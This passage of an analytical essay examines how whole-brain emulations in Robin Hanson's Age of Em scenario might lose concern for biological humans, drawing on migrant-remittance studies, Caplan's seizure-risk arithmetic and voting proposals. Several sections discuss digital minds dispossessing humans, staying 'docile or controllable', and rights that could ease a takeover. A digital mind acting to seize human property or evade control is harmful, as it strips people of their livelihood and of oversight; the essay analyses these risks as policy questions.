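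The evidence also covers only a few decades. *Understanding the Decline in Remittances to Mexico in 2025* (Khoury, 2026) reports that migrants in the United States now send money to relatives for up to 30 years. At S = 1,000, an upload would reach 30 subjective years 11 days after she was switched on.

### Generations that never lived there

The children of emigrants mostly do much less for their parents' country. In *The Link Between the Transnational Behaviour and Integration of the Second Generation*, Fokkema, Lessard-Phillips and colleagues (2012) looked at how often they sent money there, visited it and followed its media. About 81% of those in 11 European cities did little of any of these, as did 89% in New York and Los Angeles. Those whose partners had emigrated from the parents' country were more involved.

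*Patterns of remittances of intra-European migrants* (2023) uses a survey in Switzerland that included emigrants and people born there to emigrant families. The Swiss-born were less likely to send money to family and friends abroad, and weaker contact with family explained more of the difference than any other factor. People who felt a strong duty to support their families were more likely to send money. After accounting for contact and duty, the researchers found no clear link between sending money and how strongly people identified with their family's country of origin. If uploads are similar, whether they help biological humans may depend more on knowing some of them than on identifying as human.

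Duty can outlast family ties, though. Meyer's team interviewed 63 migrants and their descendants for a study of ties between Fulpmes, a small Austrian town, and the Turkish city of Uşak. Grandchildren of the first migrants could not imagine sending money to uncles or cousins in Turkey, but they did send zekat, the alms of 2.5% of their assets that Muslims who can afford it owe each year. Meyer thinks they found this easier because alms don't put a relative in their debt. This is one community, so it may not be typical.

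The young people also gave to causes outside Turkey, and the community had earlier paid for most of a mosque in Fulpmes. A principle can keep people generous without making them give to the old country. An upload who gave a fixed share of her income to whoever she thought needed it most might usually give it to other uploads.

For uploads, the equivalent of an emigrant's grandchild would be a mind that had never had a biological body. Hanson expects uploads to reproduce mainly by copying and to raise few children. A copy of someone scanned at 30 remembers 30 years of biological life, so she is like another emigrant rather than an emigrant's child. But Hanson also expects a social division between uploads who remember the human era and those who don't, so he evidently thinks some uploads won't remember it.

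Average concern for biological humans could decline without any upload changing her mind. If 1,000 uploads kept all their concern, and 9,000 minds with no human past and no interest in humans joined them, average concern would fall by 90%. Visits to relatives wouldn't prevent this, because the newcomers would have no human relatives. To start caring about humans, they would need to learn about them from uploads who remembered being human, or meet some biological people and come to like them.

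Conversely, every upload might care less about biological humans each subjective year while average concern held steady, because new uploads with fresh attachments kept replacing older ones.

### Short careers and fresh copies

If Hanson is right that uploads would retire within a few subjective centuries, hardly any would spend a thousand subjective years at high speed. Under the halving rule, an upload who retired to S = 1 after a subjective century would still have about a quarter of her original concern at the end of the calendar year, compared with a millionth if she had kept running fast.

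Many uploads would be closer to their biological lives than that. Hanson expects most uploads to be near the age at which they work best, which he puts at 50 or more. He also expects later scans to be of young people. Someone scanned at 25 and now aged 50 would have spent only 25 subjective years away from her body. The halving rule would leave her with 71% of her concern and the square-root rule with 20%. Even a copy that exists for only a few hours inherits its original's distance from biological life, so a copy of an upload who left her body 80 subjective years ago starts out 80 subjective years away from it.

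A copy started from the original scan has lived no subjective time since the scan. She remembers walking into the clinic and expects to see her brother at the weekend. If the scan is a calendar year old, he is a year older than she remembers, while the oldest copies from the same scan may have lived through centuries. If firms replaced each retiring worker with a fresh copy, so that workers were always spread evenly across careers of a subjective century, average concern would stay at about 54% under the halving rule, or 19% under the square-root rule, for as long as firms kept using the scan.

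These figures assume that a fresh copy loses concern no faster than the first one did. But she would arrive in a society that had changed greatly since her scan. In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson points out that ten doublings of the economy, which could take ten months, would span at least ten subjective centuries. By then, uploads might regard visits to biological relatives as childish or a waste of money, and a newcomer who wanted to do well would have reason to agree.

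Firms would also have to want fresh copies. Hanson expects them to train one upload and then copy her many times, which is cheaper than training each copy from the original scan. A firm could keep copying the same trained worker until her skills went out of date, and only then go back to somebody younger.

### New arrivals, visits and rituals

Newly uploaded people would bring more recent memories of biological life and would still have living biological relatives. Remittances to Mexico show how much newcomers can matter. Khoury estimates that about 570,000 Mexicans in the United States stopped sending money in 2025 after doing so for decades, while only 36,000 young people already living there started sending it. New migrants had made up for such losses in earlier years, but fewer came in 2025, and deportations rose. Remittances to Mexico fell by 4.6%, even though the average payment rose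 from $490 to $520.

This kind of immigration would seem very slow to uploads at S = 1,000. If 10,000 people uploaded every calendar day, only about 3,650 would arrive in each subjective year. If new arrivals started at a human pace and made friends among slower uploads, the fastest uploads might rarely meet them.

Visits to biological friends could renew concern in people who had already been uploads for a long time. If each visit restored all of it, which is a generous assumption, then under the halving rule the concern of an upload who saw her brother once a calendar week would never fall below 77%. With monthly visits, each gap would last 83 years for her, and her concern would fall to just under a third before each visit, even though her brother would probably think they were keeping in touch well.

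She might do better with frequent small reminders. In *Retention of Spanish Vocabulary Over 8 Years* (Bahrick and Phelps, 1987), 35 people learned 50 Spanish words and relearned them at different intervals. Eight years later, people remembered words best if they had learned them easily and gone back to them every 30 days. At S = 1,000, thirty subjective days pass in 43 minutes, so her brother could not supply reminders that often, but recordings could. Hanson expects uploads to keep recordings of their lives, and thinks they could afford to save a copy of their mind every five subjective minutes. An upload who suspected she had grown cold could run an early copy of herself for an hour and ask what that copy thought she owed her brother.

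Rituals might help people who would never think of doing this. Hanson expects uploads to become more religious than people in rich countries are today, and to hold more communal rituals, perhaps including group singing. They would need their own calendar, since Christmas would come once every thousand subjective years. He also predicts that uploads would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. A ceremony of thanks to the people who were scanned could leave everyone feeling grateful without helping the humans still alive. A ritual that required a payment, as zekat does, would probably protect them better.

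Uploads would have to choose most of these remedies, and they would have less reason to do so as their concern faded. An upload who cared about her brother in her first subjective year could act before she lost that concern. She could put money in trust for him, book regular visits, or instruct someone to start a fresh copy of her whenever she had gone a subjective century without asking how he was.

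## From low regard to treatment

An upload who forgot her brother might still do him no harm. His welfare would then depend on what he owned and whether anyone could take it and wanted to. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a future in which uploads look down on biological humans, yet humans live comfortably. Humans would earn no wages, because uploads would do nearly every job better, so they would live on investments in the upload economy, far from the cities where uploads work. Hanson told MIT IDE that humans would collectively be rich and have the rest of the Earth to themselves, "at least for a while".

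### Low status and secure property

Hanson expects slowness to become a mark of low status. He thinks working uploads would look down on the slow, who would mostly be humans, retired uploads and people who live away from city centres. Bosses would run fast, while poor uploads would often have to run slowly to save money. Fast uploads would hear news first and pick up new fashions sooner. A slow mind might seem close to death, since civilization could collapse before it had lived through another day. But Hanson thinks slow uploads might earn some respect for taking a long view, and that others would trust a few of them with long-term investments.

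People can look down on a group without wanting to harm it. Hanson draws on this distinction when he compares humans living alongside uploads to retired people today. He argues that we don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and partly because we have many social ties to them. Uploads might hold back for the same reasons if they shared those systems with humans and still had many direct ties to them.

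Hanson admits an obvious weakness in the comparison. Working people expect to retire, but uploads don't expect to become biological. He answers that retired uploads would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans, since they would live on their savings and struggle to follow the politics of faster minds. Working uploads who let someone rob humans would set a precedent that could be used against them when they retire.

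That precedent would frighten them only if a law that hurt humans was likely to hurt retired uploads too. But a law could take the property of everyone with a biological brain and leave uploads' savings alone. Nazi Germany took the property of its Jewish citizens while most other Germans kept theirs. Working uploads would have more reason to hesitate if humans and retired uploads held shares in the same funds, because seizing the human shares could start a panic that ruined everyone. This may be why Hanson recommends mixing human and upload institutions.

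Retirees also have protections that biological humans might lack. They vote, most workers have retired relatives, and they usually hear about a proposed pension cut in time to protest. Most humans might have no relatives among the uploads. Even with these protections, retirees can have their pensions cut, as happened repeatedly in Greece after 2010. The comparison therefore gives humans some reason to hope they would keep much of their property, but less reason to expect they would keep all of it.

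### Caplan's criticism and Hanson's reply

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, complained on Econlib that the book says "vanishingly little" about the lives of biological humans. Hanson claims to take no position on whether uploads are conscious, but Caplan thought a truly neutral writer would give humans half the book. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that very little happens to humans during the upload era, so giving them equal space would make the book very short.

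In a second post on Econlib, Caplan called this answer bizarre, because Hanson also says that humans would become rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to politics and religion.

Caplan's argument is stronger. An era that lasted a year or two would give humans little time to change their habits, but losing all paid work in that time would be a very big event. In his chapter summaries, Hanson also gives a different reason for saying little about humans. He says their fate is harder to predict because they are marginal. If that is the real reason, humans should not be reassured by how little the book says about them.

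The most important missing detail is how humans would divide their wealth. Hanson says they would be rich collectively, but people without savings would have neither wages nor investments. He advises readers to own assets that don't depend on wages, which doesn't help someone who rents his flat and still owes money on his car. That person would need charity or tax-funded support. Caplan would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. If he is right, many more people would need such help, because few could live on modest investments at that rate of growth.

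Caplan also objects to calling humans marginal. If humans own most of the economy, he argues, they are in charge of it, just as shareholders are in charge of a firm without doing any of its work. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly, while Caplan thinks humans would own everything because uploads would be slaves. Humans could still get richer as their share fell. If the economy grew 4,000-fold in a year and humans' share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would end the year 40 times as rich.

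### The chance of losing everything

Caplan's strongest objection is about time. Suppose each generation of uploads has only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own. Many generations would pass in a calendar year, so he puts the risk at around 40% per calendar year. The calculation is:

chance of seizure in a calendar year = 1 − 0.995^G, where G is the number of upload generations in that year

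A risk of 40% requires about 100 generations. At S = 1,000, a calendar year would contain only 40 generations of 25 subjective years each, which gives a risk of 18%. If each generation lasted a subjective century, there would be ten generations and the risk would be about 5%.

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan pressed him to say whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. One possible answer is that the risk might fall over time, since a property system that has survived 40 generations is probably sturdier than a new one. But 0.5% is also very generous, because with 25-year generations it means one seizure every 5,000 years on average. If uploads seized the property of a rich minority once every 500 subjective years, humans would have an 86% chance of losing everything within a calendar year.

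Caplan's figure is too precise, but his point holds. For a human to keep his savings through an 80-year life, upload society would have to respect his claim to them for 80,000 subjective years, far longer than any legal system has lasted.

Caplan doesn't expect this disaster. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he thinks humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. He expects humans to pick docile people, whose copies would pose no serious threat. But uploads who owned nothing would have no savings to protect, so they would lack one of the main reasons Hanson gives for uploads to respect property. Humans would then need uploads to stay docile or controllable for thousands of subjective years.

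### Four possible outcomes

How uploads treated humans would depend on what it cost as well as on how much they cared. The table sets out four possibilities.

| Outcome | Regard it requires | How cost affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration: a human's interests count as much as an upload's | Full | Harder to sustain if humans cost more to support and take longer to consult |
| Affectionate guardianship: uploads look after humans but decide for them | Much for their welfare, less for their wishes | Likely if supporting humans is cheap but waiting for their answers is expensive |
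| Neglect: uploads leave humans to themselves | Almost none | Harmless until uploads want the same land, water or energy |
| Dispossession: uploads take what humans own | Too little to outweigh the gain | More tempting the more humans own and the less they can resist |

Equal consideration could leave a human without property destitute, even though it sounds the safest of these. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a state that pays everyone a basic income. If it paid every mind the same amount and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If the state tried to give everyone equal benefits instead, most of the money would go to digital minds, because supporting a human for a day could cost as much as supporting a digital mind for a year. Humans who relied on this income would need either special treatment or limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest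 one such limit, which is to require anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money for its needs.

They also compare protecting humans with protecting other minorities that cost a lot to support, such as "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". The elderly can say what they want and vote for it, while rhinos depend on guardians who decide what is good for them. Speed would push even kind uploads towards treating humans like the rhinos. If an upload gave her brother a day to think about an operation, she would wait 2.7 subjective years for his answer. She could decide for him at once, so she might stop asking him without ever concluding that his wishes didn't matter.

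Neglect would do little harm while uploads stayed in a few cities. But according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson thinks later economies could fill the Earth within a few decades. Uploads with nothing against humans might use a river to cool their computers, which could heat the water and kill the fish that people downstream eat. The reviewer expects humans' comfortable retirement to end soon anyway, as cleverer uploads outcompete them and resources flow to companies that uploads control. Humans could lose most of their wealth this way without anyone breaking the law.

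The more humans owned, the more uploads would gain by dispossessing them. If humans held 90% of all wealth, taking it would make uploads ten times as rich. If humans held 0.01%, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, taking it would make uploads only 0.01% richer, which would hardly be worth the upheaval. Humans would be most tempting to rob when they owned nearly everything, though they would also have the most power to resist then. Even when humans owned little, a small gang could make a fortune by robbing them, so they would need protection from crime even if upload society as a whole had no reason to rob them.

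Uploads could also dispossess humans while caring a lot about them. In Hanson's scenario, most uploads earn barely enough to keep running. They might regret taking a rich human's second house but think they needed it more.

### Laws made at the wrong speed

Upload lawmakers who wished humans well could still harm them by making laws on their own timescale. If a law allowed 30 subjective days for public objections, a human would have 43 minutes. While that person slept for eight hours, uploads could spend 11 subjective months proposing, debating and passing a law, and hearing the first appeals against it.

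Taxes could do more damage, even if nobody meant any harm. Suppose uploads taxed savings at 1% per subjective year, at S = 1,000. In Hanson's fast-growing economy, investments would earn slightly less than that, so an upload's savings would shrink by less than 0.2% a subjective year and she would hardly notice. But her brother would pay the tax a thousand times in a calendar year and have about 18% of his money left. If the economy grew as slowly as Caplan expects, he would have almost nothing left.

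Humans might also have too few votes to change such a law. Hanson thinks one vote per upload would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. If human votes were also weighted by speed, eight million uploads at S = 1,000 would have as many votes as all eight billion humans.

In *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how democracy could work if people could copy themselves. One reader wondered whether an upload running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since she would experience a four-year government as lasting 40 years. Another reader objected on practical grounds that this would let the rich buy votes if uploads could buy speed.

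Giving each mind one vote wouldn't protect humans either if uploads numbered in the trillions, and it would reward anyone who made many slow copies of herself. Weighting votes by speed would remove that incentive, because a thousand copies at S = 1 would have as many votes as one upload at S = 1,000 and would cost about as much to run. But an upload who retired from S = 1,000 to human speed would drop from a thousand votes to one, so working uploads would have a selfish reason to oppose the weighting, and humans would benefit if they succeeded.

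### Protection that doesn't depend on sympathy

One reader of *Ideas wanted* suggested making new copies wait before they could vote, so that they had time to become different from their originals. Another pointed out that children already wait 18 years. At S = 1,000, a wait of 18 subjective years would hardly protect humans, because it would end in less than a week. A wait of one calendar month would keep an upload from voting for her first 83 subjective years, which is most of a career in Hanson's forecast, so a delay long enough to help humans would shut most working uploads out of politics.

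Another proposal is to fix the total number of votes. Everyone who has a vote today would keep it, and anyone who made a copy would share that vote with the copy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for people who duplicate themselves. If all uploads came from 300 people, they would share 300 votes, while humans would have about eight billion. Trillions of uploads would probably not accept this for long, especially if they ran the police and the courts.

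A third idea from the same discussion is to replace elected leaders with a composite mind built from memories that everyone contributes. Copies of one person would have nearly the same memories, so a crowd of them would have little more influence than that person alone. A leader who remembered being poor or losing a child might understand people in the same position. But nobody knows how to combine memories, and people who remember a hardship don't always sympathize with those still going through it.

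Fixed property claims might require less of uploads. Shulman and Bostrom think preserving humans' property rights and some of their privileges could be a defensible compromise. To make the arrangement last, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. Designers might build that wish into a new kind of mind, but an upload begins with the wishes of the person scanned, so humans could only choose whom to scan or alter the copies afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about engineering minds to consent, and ask how we would feel about doing the same to children. They also warn that a digital majority with equal votes would be entitled to control the property system, so the security of a human's claim would depend on that majority's support.

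Giving uploads property could strengthen their support for the legal system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue humans, mainly to protect them from serious injustice. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. For example, an upload who could own a company might buy up her brother's town. But an upload with a pension would want the courts to keep working, while one with no rights would lose nothing if the legal system collapsed.

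Uploads might also need a right to slow down. A Gizmodo article that quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg raises the question of whether an emulation would have the right to live in real time. With such a right, an upload could refuse to run at the speed her employer wanted. She could also keep in touch with her biological brother at his pace, but the right would not help humans who knew no uploads.

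Hanson's advice to mix human and upload institutions would help that human more, because it doesn't require anyone to know him. If his savings and an upload's pension were in the same fund, under the same contract, the upload would have a reason to object when anyone tried to change the terms, even while he was asleep.
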